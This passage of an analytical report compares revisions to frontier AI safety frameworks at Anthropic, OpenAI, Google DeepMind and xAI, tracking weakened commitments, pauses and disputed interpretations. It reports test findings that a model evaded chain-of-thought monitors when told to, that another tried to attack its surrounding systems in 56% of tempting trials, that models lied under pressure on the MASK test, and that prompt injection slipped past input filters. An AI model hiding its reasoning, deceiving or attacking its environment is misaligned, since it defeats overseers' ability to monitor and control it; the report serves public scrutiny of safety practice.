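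Anthropic defends this result in its changelog, arguing that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and that progress may continue at a steady pace if AI's help only offsets a slowdown elsewhere. The position is coherent, and the test about replacing staff still applies. But in the example, AI already produces most of the progress, and the company could rely on it heavily without having to treat any model as highly capable.

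A smaller edit to the same passage also makes the condition harder to meet. Version 3.1 required only that the trend "could lead to" still faster acceleration, while version 3.4 requires that this seem "likely". Anthropic explains the new comparison in the changelog but doesn't mention this edit.

Anthropic said it limited access to unredacted reports because some facts that are important to the risk are too sensitive to share with a growing workforce. All regular-clearance staff still get a minimally redacted copy. But in version 3.0, Anthropic had described wide internal circulation as a check on its redactions, since employees could object if the public version hid too much. Two hundred readers can still provide that check, unless Anthropic chooses people who are unlikely to object.

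### The new system in use

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, describing its risks as of 15 July. That is exactly the 30-day gap allowed by version 3.4, which took effect a week before the cut-off date.

METR reviewed the report in November and concluded that the report had understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR had also studied internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

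METR's findings support GovAI's concern about self-reporting, since the report was too optimistic on the subject that the most important threshold covers. They also show a benefit of the new system: Anthropic had published a specific assessment, so an outside group with access could show where it was wrong. Under the old policy, METR would have had less to check. The redactions limit this benefit because other researchers can't see the evidence behind METR's estimate.

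On 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The threshold allows this because it covers expected as well as observed acceleration. Declaring it early was the cautious choice. It is also some evidence that a company is more willing to admit to danger when the consequences are weaker.

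The consequences were certainly weaker. Version 2.2 called for at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which was supposed to stop theft by state-level attackers, if Anthropic observed or projected a dramatic acceleration. The old and new thresholds use different baselines, so meeting one doesn't prove that Anthropic would have met the other. But after a similar finding in 2025, Anthropic would have had to reach that standard, hold back, or invoke the footnote about careless rivals. Under version 3.4, the finding triggers outside review of heavily redacted reports and activates the two promises to delay. With OpenAI and Google close behind, Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that no rival would soon have such a model. Showing that every rival had contained the risk would be at least as hard.

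### A pause without a rule

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had nonetheless delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

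Nothing in version 3.4 clearly required this restraint unless Anthropic had decided that it held a significant lead. The restraint is therefore the best evidence so far that the company will sometimes hold back when no rule requires it. It also counts against the simplest criticism of version 3.0, that Anthropic removed the pause rule because it never intended to pause. Anthropic's log of updates lists no case in which that rule stopped a training run.

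The delay was also small. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One likely reason is that research on smaller models continues, so Anthropic can use much of what it learns when the large run starts. The old policy might have required a halt of years. Nobody has seen Anthropic face that choice, and its acceptance of a six-week delay doesn't show whether it would accept a much longer one.

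With discretion instead of a rule, Anthropic could act on a general worry about security without proving that a model had crossed a threshold, which its tests often can't establish. It could also hold back releases over problems that its policy doesn't list. But Anthropic credited the old policy with making teams build safeguards in advance, because a launch depended on them. A discretionary pause can't do that, since staff can't prepare for a condition that nobody has written down. Rivals can't rely on such a pause either, so it gives them little reason to hold back in return.

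A fair comparison must also account for the old rule's weakness. Anthropic wrote it, and rewrote it before the hardest part applied. If a company can replace a rule whenever it becomes too burdensome, the rule restrains the company mainly by making the change visible and embarrassing. This still has some value, because critics could quote the old text next to the new when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February. They will have no such commitment to cite if Anthropic decides not to delay the model after next.

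Public criticism may have partly taken the rule's place. On 18 November, twelve days before Amodei's announcement, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited Anthropic's decision to drop unilateral pause commitments. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November, the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

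Such a mixed group probably disagreed about what Anthropic should do instead, so the statement is better evidence of lost trust than of any particular failing. The timing doesn't show that the statement caused the delay, which Anthropic may have been planning for weeks. But the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had more reason than usual to care about its reputation. Restraint that depends on this kind of pressure could fade when people stop paying attention.

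One of the measures Amodei announced does look like a rule, with a clear trigger and a fixed length. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. But Amodei announced the wait outside the Responsible Scaling Policy, so Anthropic could end it without a new version, a redline or a board vote.

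## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

OpenAI has revised its framework once and Google DeepMind has revised its own three times, so there are fewer edits to compare than for Anthropic, which has made eight revisions. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also faced accusations of loosening a promise without editing it, by interpreting an existing sentence in a way that required less of them.

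### From the beta to version 2

Under the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI would rate each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It would rate each model with and without safeguards. It could release a model only if the rating with safeguards was Medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that rating was High or lower.

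In version 2, published in April 2025, OpenAI rates only the model's underlying abilities, then judges separately whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI called its old method of repeating the capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed". That criticism is fair, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests can score low on a test and still be vulnerable to a jailbreak. But OpenAI's leaders decide what counts as sufficient, whereas the old threshold, Medium, was a level on a published scale.

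OpenAI also removed the Low and Medium levels, explaining that they were "not operationally involved" in its work. This seems inconsistent with the beta, in which Medium was the highest rating a model could have at release.

The table compares some of the main provisions. The last column shows what OpenAI told readers in its changelog.

| Subject | Beta | Version 2 | In the changelog? |
|---|---|---|---|
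| Tracked categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Yes |
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical | Yes |
| Timing of tests | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before each covered deployment, and during development if forecasts point to a severe risk | No |
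| Independent audits of test results | Required, at intervals set by the Safety Advisory Group | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it | No |
| Emergency drills | Recommended at least yearly | None | Yes |
| Critical cyber threshold, first test | Zero-day exploits "across all software projects" | Zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | No |

The change to the cyber threshold made the framework stricter, since a model no longer has to be able to break all software to meet it. When OpenAI declared Astra a Critical model in September 2026, it described the model's abilities in words that closely follow the rewritten test. Astra might not have met the beta's version, although it could still have qualified under the unchanged second test, which covers new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI weakened 30 of the 32 promises it changed in that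 revision, but the edit to the cyber threshold probably made it easier to hold Astra back.

### The categories OpenAI dropped

Under the beta, a model reached High in persuasion if its content could sway people as effectively as someone able to change a whole country's politics. It reached Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The beta's first worked example was a model rated High in persuasion.

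Under version 2, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not already achievable with existing tools), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet these criteria, and instead addresses it through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse.

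This reasoning is more convincing for the High level than for the Critical one. A model that swings an election does serious harm, but not obviously the kind that OpenAI counts. A model that can talk almost anyone into almost anything is different, and OpenAI called this a "powerful weapon for controlling nation-states" in the beta.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a Research Category, its new label for dangers it studies but hasn't fully built into its rules. Anthropic, by contrast, added early risk tiers for "Harmful Manipulation" to its compliance framework in March 2026, according to the changelog that Zhu reproduces.

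The beta's persuasion tests covered deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information. Version 2 still includes both, but under its Research Categories. It lists deception as a way for a model to undermine its safeguards, and social engineering as part of acting autonomously over long periods.

OpenAI also made nuclear and radiological threats a Research Category, for a different reason. It wrote that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. This is honest about the limits of its tests, but it means a danger can lose its threshold because a company can't measure it, even if the danger hasn't shrunk.

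Version 2 also split up the model autonomy category. Self-improvement stayed a Tracked Category, while a model's ability to survive and copy itself became a research topic. Under the beta, a model rated High in autonomy could not be released until safeguards lowered the rating. Version 2's specific guidelines for a High rating in self-improvement list only stronger security.

### Fine-tuned models and outside access

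Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further for a particular purpose, can bring out dangerous abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal. In the beta, OpenAI promised to test versions of each model that had no safeguards and were fine-tuned for the kind of misuse being tested. In version 2, it promises to test a model that almost never refuses, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what it would do if it planned to release the weights.

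According to a footnote, models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses from an earlier model that was below High will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures. OpenAI doesn't mention the footnote in the changelog, and Zhu counts it as a silent weakening.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models. Fortune reported that Adler was still happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, and that he noted the company didn't strictly have to.

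The exemption is defensible, because a compressed copy is usually no more capable than the original, and testing every variant would take up staff time. The exemption also doesn't apply if OpenAI has reason to believe that a model has become significantly more capable, but a company often finds this out by testing. The exemption matters less now than it did in 2025, since it doesn't cover models derived from one that has reached High.

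The change to OpenAI's promise on outside access is clearer. In the beta, OpenAI said it would "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. Version 2 leaves such access to OpenAI's discretion. If OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants deeper testing, it will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible", and a similar clause covers tests of its safeguards. Zhu found no mention of this change in the changelog or the announcement.

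OpenAI still works with outsiders. In August 2026 it said government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test Astra's capabilities. But it could skip such tests for the next model without breaking version 2 of its framework.

### Twelve entries for 42 changes

Of the 42 material changes that Zhu found, OpenAI fully announced 18, partly announced 14 and didn't mention the other 10.

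Some of the twelve changelog entries are much more candid than others. In the tenth, OpenAI says plainly that it will "deprioritize safety drills". In the twelfth, it says that it will "clarify the governance process", but version 2 drops two governance promises made in the beta. Staff were to send a monthly risk report to the board as well as to the company's leaders, and those leaders were to consult the board when appointing the Safety Advisory Group. The board's safety committee can still reverse decisions and demand reports, but it has to know when a report is needed.

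Mowshowitz advised readers of *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* not to rely on the changelog because it was incomplete, and Zhu's count supports that advice. But OpenAI also left the stricter cyber threshold out of the changelog, though it had good reason to publicize it, so at least some of the omissions look more like carelessness than concealment.

### Google DeepMind's versions 2.0 and 3.0

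Google DeepMind called its September 2025 announcement "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework". More than half of the changes Zhu found in version 3.0 were weakenings. The company fully announced only eight changes, three of them strengthenings and five additions.

Several of the weakenings affect what the company does after it decides that a model is safe enough. Version 2.0 listed the sources the company would use to monitor released models, while version 3.0 refers only to "post-market monitoring". Version 2.0 said that the safety case, a structured argument that a model's risk is acceptable, "will be updated through red-teaming" (deliberate attacks by testers). In version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". As the first section described, three named councils also became an "appropriate governance function".

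Together, these edits give readers less to check, although each has an innocent explanation. Councils merge, sources of information change, and a company may not want to rewrite its framework every time. Suppose an outside tester finds a way around a released model's safeguards. Under version 2.0, a reader could check whether such reports fed into the company's monitoring, expect further attacks by testers to inform the safety case, and ask a named council what it had decided. Version 3.0 only allows for the safety case to be updated if necessary, and doesn't specify who judges that or who makes the update.

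Readers could learn little of this from the announcement. The company wrote that it had "sharpened" its definitions of capability levels, although it had deleted the "2x" from one of them. Readers could at least tell from that statement which part of the framework to check. The announcement didn't mention 13 other changes, even by theme.

### Version 3.1 as a counterexample

In April 2026, Google DeepMind strengthened ten promises and weakened six in version 3.1 of its framework, so the framework has not been in steady decline.

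This is good evidence that developers don't only loosen their frameworks, and that a company that has loosened one won't necessarily keep doing so. But it doesn't show that Google DeepMind made up for its earlier weakenings. Weakenings outnumber strengthenings by 23 to 17 over the two revisions, and the counts don't show whether the ten promises strengthened in the later revision were as important as the 17 weakened seven months earlier.

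The company's reporting of changes improved less than the changes themselves. It described more of them in version 3.1, but it fully announced none of the 23 weakenings in the two revisions. Version 3.1 was still the latest when Zhu compiled the list of versions in September 2026.

### Loosening a promise without editing it

A safety framework contains many words that need interpretation, such as "hardened", "material" and "large-scale". The developer interprets them itself, usually in private and often just before a release. If it chooses a narrow reading, the promise binds it less, but the text stays the same, so Zhu's method would record no change.

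The clearest case involves GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Zach Stein-Perlman had pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that cybersecurity was the only category in version 2 that triggered safeguards against misalignment. These safeguards, such as having other AI systems monitor a model's actions, protect against a model that does harm on its own initiative. GPT-5.3-Codex was therefore the first real test of that requirement.

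According to Gallagher, OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards. On page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the requirement to cover only models also capable of "long-range autonomy", or carrying out a long series of actions without human direction. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Adler concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

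OpenAI's reading has some support in version 2. The framework's table has one column for risks and another for safeguards. In the risk column for cybersecurity, OpenAI describes a model that gets past the company's monitoring and containment, and says this could happen "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. If that is the danger, it makes some sense to require the safeguards only when a model has both abilities. In an appendix, OpenAI also accepts a lack of autonomy as one way to show that a model is safe in this respect.

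But the safeguards column has no such condition. It requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of any model that is High in cybersecurity. The appendix also calls for evaluations showing that the model can't act autonomously, and a company without a robust evaluation can't show that. So the critics seem to have the better reading. OpenAI's later conduct also supports them. In August it tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out a dangerous ability, whereas in February it had treated a similar uncertainty as a reason not to apply the full safeguards.

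This doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous or that the protections OpenAI did use were poor. If OpenAI sincerely meant the narrower rule, outsiders had misunderstood the commitment for ten months. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but no outside body does this for safety frameworks. OpenAI could have ended the argument by amending the sentence, and anyone comparing versions would have seen the change.

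### What counts as a new model

The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think, described in the section on counts and scores, is partly about which model Deep Think was running on. Even if Google is right that it was still Gemini 3 Pro, the company's framework leaves a question of interpretation.

Gallagher quotes Google as promising new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Deep Think scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a reasoning benchmark. On a plain reading, that is a material increase in performance, whether or not the underlying model changed. A reasoning mode can make the same model more useful to an attacker.

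In Google's defence, a higher score on abstract puzzles doesn't necessarily mean that a model has come closer to a dangerous threshold in biology or hacking. Google also said it had carried out additional safety evaluations. A company can keep a promise to test without publishing the results, but outsiders then can't verify that it did.

OpenAI's framework handles this problem better than Google's. In it, OpenAI says it will test models at their most capable settings, and the framework also covers significant changes to how an existing model is deployed. If Google adopted similar wording, it would matter less which underlying model was in use.

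A third argument about interpretation began in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that some AI safety experts thought OpenAI might already have passed its own red lines. Whether the break-in met the second test for Critical depends partly on how new the method was and how well defended Hugging Face was, and version 2 sets no threshold for either. OpenAI evidently thought the break-in didn't qualify, since it later called Astra, which wasn't involved, its first Critical model.

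### The August 2026 pause

OpenAI's posts show a more complicated sequence of events than the August news coverage, which led many readers to believe that OpenAI had stopped training because its framework required it to. Fortune (2026), for example, reported the two-week pause and explained that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached Critical.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Main reason it gave |
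|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | The Hugging Face incident |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that fell short of new security controls | It couldn't rule out the Critical level |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold | Both of the above, plus fast progress in its research |
| 28 August | Restarted a large run it had paused | New safety and security requirements were in place |
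| 1 September | Declared Astra a Critical model | Further tests and expert assessments |

OpenAI wrote that it paused the training after the break-in to secure the systems it trains models on. The two-week pause was therefore not a response to a Critical rating, and the formal rating came four days after OpenAI had restarted the large run. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its written account addresses the pause itself and is more specific.

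The framework still had an effect, because the possibility of a Critical rating led OpenAI to hold back some Astra work and to monitor Astra whenever it was used with tools. OpenAI said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays". It estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risk. It is impossible to say how much of the delay the framework caused, because the break-in alone would have justified many of the same measures.

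Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a broader reason in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). He wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". This is more a general intention than a rule, and it is consistent with a company reacting to several worries at once.

### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

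Version 2 says that if a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only some of its work on Astra and continued the rest under tighter controls.

Read strictly, the rule seems to require more than that. OpenAI's framework contained no published Critical standard when the company found that Astra might have reached that level. But on 7 August OpenAI had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and a company that stopped everything at the first sign of danger might become slower to report those signs. The halt also ends under the rule once OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, and OpenAI began describing new controls that same day. However, a separate passage requires the safeguards to work during development, so OpenAI couldn't comply just by writing them down.

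OpenAI described a similar case in the beta's second worked example, where staff forecast that a model would become Critical in cybersecurity within six months. Training stops until safeguards bring the risk down to High, and outside auditors confirm this before development continues. OpenAI had much less warning with Astra. It announced on 7 August that it had reached its conclusion about the model the night before, after evaluations over the previous few days. Version 2 doesn't require an audit, so OpenAI could decide for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

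That decision was difficult. One of the main safeguards is a system that monitors Astra's chain of thought for signs of trouble. When OpenAI released Astra, it reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI replied to this worry by pointing to Astra's behaviour in simulated hacking tests designed to tempt a model into attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so 56% of the time, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence if a model is better at hiding its reasoning. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both results, though an independent auditor might not have agreed that the safeguards were sufficient.

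### Two frameworks, and a third version to come

OpenAI now has two frameworks, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework, dated May 2026, is its official framework under California's frontier AI law and the public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law currently requires.

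This arrangement resembles Anthropic's, which Gallagher criticises for keeping the detailed promises in a voluntary document and the vaguer ones in the legal document. That criticism applies to OpenAI only if its legal document is also the weaker of the two. But anyone tracking OpenAI's promises now has to read both, because the company could drop a practice from the Preparedness Framework without changing the legal document.

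OpenAI is also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but no version 3 appears to have been published yet. When OpenAI declared Astra a Critical model on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 version. In that version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. This was only an expectation, so OpenAI didn't break a promise. But when its model reached the framework's highest danger level, the relevant safeguards were set out mostly in blog posts, which OpenAI can replace without a changelog.

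## How xAI set and then removed numerical release limits

OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide case by case whether a model's safeguards are good enough. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, instead added two numerical release limits to its framework in August 2025, then removed them in June 2026. These limits were measured scores that a model had to meet before xAI could deploy it. Zhu found no revision account for either change.

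### Five versions side by side

On 10 February 2025, xAI published a draft framework for future models not yet in development. Under the draft, Grok would apply extra safeguards to requests that could lead to mass violence, except when they came from trusted users such as safety auditors. A second draft, published ten days later, also exempted information "already readily and easily available, including by an internet search". In later versions, xAI warned that a model could help attackers by compiling knowledge for them, and much of that knowledge may be easy to find piece by piece. The exemption could therefore cover harmful help, even though refusing to repeat an encyclopedia protects nobody.

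xAI promised an updated version within three months and took six. xAI (2025) published it on 20 August as its Risk Management Framework. On 30 December, xAI (2025) renamed it the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and adapted it to Californian law. xAI (2026) rewrote it much more heavily on 30 June 2026, borrowing terms from the EU's Code of Practice.

| Subject | February 2025 drafts | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
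|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology and chemistry queries | No limit | Fewer than 1 in 20 answered | Unchanged | No published limit |
| Dishonesty on the MASK test | Under 50%, as an example | Under 1 in 2 | Unchanged | MASK not named |
| Tests of dangerous knowledge and skills | Five named, with example limits | Four named, without limits | Unchanged | None named |
| Outside red teams | Will test Grok's safeguards | No promise | No promise | No promise |
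| Size of harm in focus | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Unchanged | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No figure |
| Imminent threat | Would notify law enforcement immediately | May notify law enforcement | Unchanged | Will report incidents to authorities when the law requires it |
| Release despite a bad test result if the benefits are greater | Possible | Possible | Possible | Clause removed |

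The drafts contained more limits than xAI later adopted, though only as placeholders such as "X% (e.g. 15%)". Six of them covered dangerous knowledge and skills, and Grok 4, xAI's flagship model in August, exceeded all six example limits. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the model scored 60% on a test of practical virology, where the example limit was 15%, and 43% on a set of hacking challenges, where it was 30%. It also scored 43% on MASK, which was within the example limit of 50%. xAI adopted the MASK limit and dropped the six that Grok 4 exceeded.

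xAI may have had an innocent reason for removing the limits. It measured Grok 4's knowledge and skills with the safeguards switched off, and the drafts don't specify whether to test models that way. GPT-4 had already scored well above the example limit for biology knowledge, so xAI may have meant the limits for models that refuse dangerous questions. By August, xAI was relying on those refusals to keep Grok 4 safe, so a limit on the model's knowledge made less sense.

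### What each limit could show

xAI tested the first limit on a private set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which it wrote with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. A model could be released if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones.

This is a sensible thing to measure because it tests whether the safeguards work on the requests they are supposed to stop. But an average doesn't show which requests get through. A model that answers 4 restricted questions in 100 passes even if those 4 are the hardest steps in making a weapon. xAI also didn't specify whether the limit applied to jailbreaks. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (AI Lab Watch, 2025) points out that someone who finds one jailbreak that always works can use it every time, however well the model resists the others. And because the questions are private, only xAI could calculate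 the score.

MASK, the test behind the second limit, is public. It has 1,000 questions and compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a potential visitor asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester also asks the model the same question neutrally. If the model's answer to the visitor contradicts its neutral answer, it counts as a lie.

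xAI used MASK as its measure for loss of control, meaning the danger that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. The connection is weak. A model that lies for its employer in a role-play is being too obedient, whereas the usual worry about loss of control is a model that pursues its own aims. A model with hidden aims might also recognise the test and answer honestly. AI Lab Watch made both objections and concluded that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The score is still useful for other purposes, since businesses build products on Grok and some of them might instruct it to mislead their customers.

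The limit was also lenient. A model could lie on 499 of the 1,000 questions and pass, and the other 501 answers didn't have to be honest, because evasions and refusals don't count as lies. Grok 2, an earlier model, had lied on 63% of the questions, been honest on 14% and avoided the rest. It would have failed, but a model that was honest just as rarely and lied on 49% would have passed.

### Two misses in a month

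The table shows the MASK results that xAI reported in its model cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Only the first four rows use the original test, so the later scores aren't comparable with them.

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Limit in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | Under 50% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | Under 50% |
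| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27%, on a modified set of questions | Under 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | 14 July 2026 | 0.67%, with new grading | None published |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 1.90%, with new grading | None published |

xAI had already released Grok 4 when it set the limit in its August framework. *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes the July launch. The first new model subject to the limit was Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI released about a week after publishing the framework. It exceeded the limit by more than 20 percentage points.

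xAI released it anyway. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company didn't mention the limit or claim an exception to it. It wrote that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because the model was for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant. But earlier in the same card, xAI explained that it had run nearly all the usual tests because people could use the model for general chat. An agent that writes and runs code also seems a strange thing to exempt from a rule about losing control of AI.

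AI Lab Watch argued that xAI had violated its framework, since the limit had no exception for coding models. That's mostly right, but the framework did say that for some kinds of release, the expected benefits might "outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". xAI could have used this provision to argue that the benefits of a coding model outweighed a bad MASK score. Instead it argued that the score didn't matter much, which is more a reason to doubt the limit than to make an exception.

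The second miss got less attention. Grok 4 Fast can answer with or without reasoning first, and it lied on 63% of the questions when it didn't reason. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) noted that the model was less honest in this mode but again didn't mention the limit. The card also contradicted itself about the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), stating in one place that xAI had used it to tell the model to be honest and in another that the deployed prompt contained no such instruction.

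Adding a few sentences about honesty to the prompt lowered the rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning and from 63% to 54% without, so the non-reasoning mode would still have missed the limit. The experiment shows how much a MASK score depends on the prompt. A developer could bring a failing model under the limit by editing the prompt, and a customer who uses a different one might undo the improvement.

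Grok 4.1 narrowly passed, with a dishonesty rate of 49% reported in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). With 1,000 questions, chance alone can move such a score by about three points either way, so xAI couldn't be confident that the true rate was below half. Grok 4.1 also lied more often than Grok 4 in both modes. The limit allowed this because it set a fixed level and didn't require new models to match old ones.

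### The limit nobody could check

xAI reported much less about the limit on restricted queries. The first three cards gave no figure for it. They did report that the models answered 0% or 1% of a broader set of harmful requests, but xAI later disclosed that a settings error had restricted this test to English. When it tested Grok 4.1 in all six intended languages, the model answered 7% of the requests with reasoning and 5% without. xAI deserves credit for admitting the error, which outsiders could hardly have found.

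The Grok 4.1 card contains the closest figures to the actual limit. They are for the input filter, which is supposed to block dangerous questions before they reach the model. The filter missed 3% of restricted biology queries and no restricted chemistry queries. When testers disguised the queries with prompt injection (text written to trick an AI system), it missed 20% of the biology queries and 12% of the chemistry queries.

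If the limit covered only plain questions, the filter alone was enough to meet it. If it also covered disguised ones, the model would have had to refuse more than three quarters of the biology queries that got past the filter to bring the overall rate below 1 in 20. It may well have, but xAI didn't publish the combined figure. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) says only that the filter stopped "almost all direct requests".

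About a week after xAI published the August framework and the Grok 4 card, AI Lab Watch found that Grok still complied with a plain request for instructions for making sarin, a nerve agent. Grok stopped complying soon afterwards. One request can't show that the overall compliance rate was above 1 in 20, but this was an early reason for doubt because safeguards should stop this kind of request first.

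### Outside red teams

In both drafts, xAI promised that "qualified external red teams" would test Grok's safeguards. It dropped the promise in August 2025 and from then on mentioned outside red teams in its framework only as possible recipients of unredacted documents. In June 2026, xAI listed red-teaming by human experts as extra evidence it considers, but didn't say that the experts would come from outside the company.

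xAI has continued to use outside testers for some models. It gave them an early version of Grok 4.20 to probe its refusals and look for deceptive behaviour, and they tested the hacking abilities of Grok 4.6 with its safeguards off. So, as at OpenAI, outside testing continued after it became optional.

Readers can't always tell who did the testing. The first version of Grok 4's model card named the UK AI Security Institute as the outside tester of the model's hacking abilities. According to AI Lab Watch, xAI removed the name a day or two later without announcing the change or updating the card's date, but still cited "third-party testing" as evidence that the model was safe.

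### What replaced the limits

In the June 2026 version, xAI applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria" to each danger, with a safety margin. Staff review "risk tiers", consider how reliable the tests are and make an overall judgement. xAI doesn't publish the criteria, the tiers or the margin's size. It also stopped naming its tests. For weapons, it now says it "may utilize" benchmarks, where it used to say it "utilizes" them.

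The effect showed within weeks in the model cards of xAI, which now also trades as SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) described the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry as "sub-threshold" without giving the threshold. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reported that the model scored below the framework's safety thresholds and cited the June version as defining them, but that version contains no numerical thresholds.

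Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test, so if xAI has a threshold for that test, it must be higher. The example limit in the February drafts was 15%, and xAI gave the average score of expert virologists as 22.1%. A threshold above 67.4% might be reasonable for a model with strong safeguards, but xAI hasn't explained why.

xAI came closest to explaining why it dropped the MASK limit in the Grok 4.5 card, where it wrote that it now tracks dishonesty "as a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". It had also changed the grading so that an answer no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This fixes a real flaw, since a model playing a zoo employee isn't deceiving anyone. But the new scores can't be used to judge whether Grok became more honest, and xAI didn't also report the score under the old grading.

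### What the same revision added

The June version is also more thorough than its predecessors in several ways. For example, xAI added harmful manipulation as a fourth main danger, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It defines this as the misuse of highly manipulative models in ways that could cause large-scale harm. OpenAI had moved in the opposite direction a year earlier, when it removed persuasion from its tracked categories.

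So far, adding manipulation to the framework has had little visible effect. xAI had been testing persuasion since Grok 4, using a game in which one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword. Grok 4.20 won 8% of the games, and xAI called the test "particularly simple". xAI published the Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 cards after the new framework took effect, but neither lists a test of manipulation. xAI may have assessed the danger without publishing the results. The framework has separate passages on how xAI deals with each of the other three dangers, but none on manipulation.

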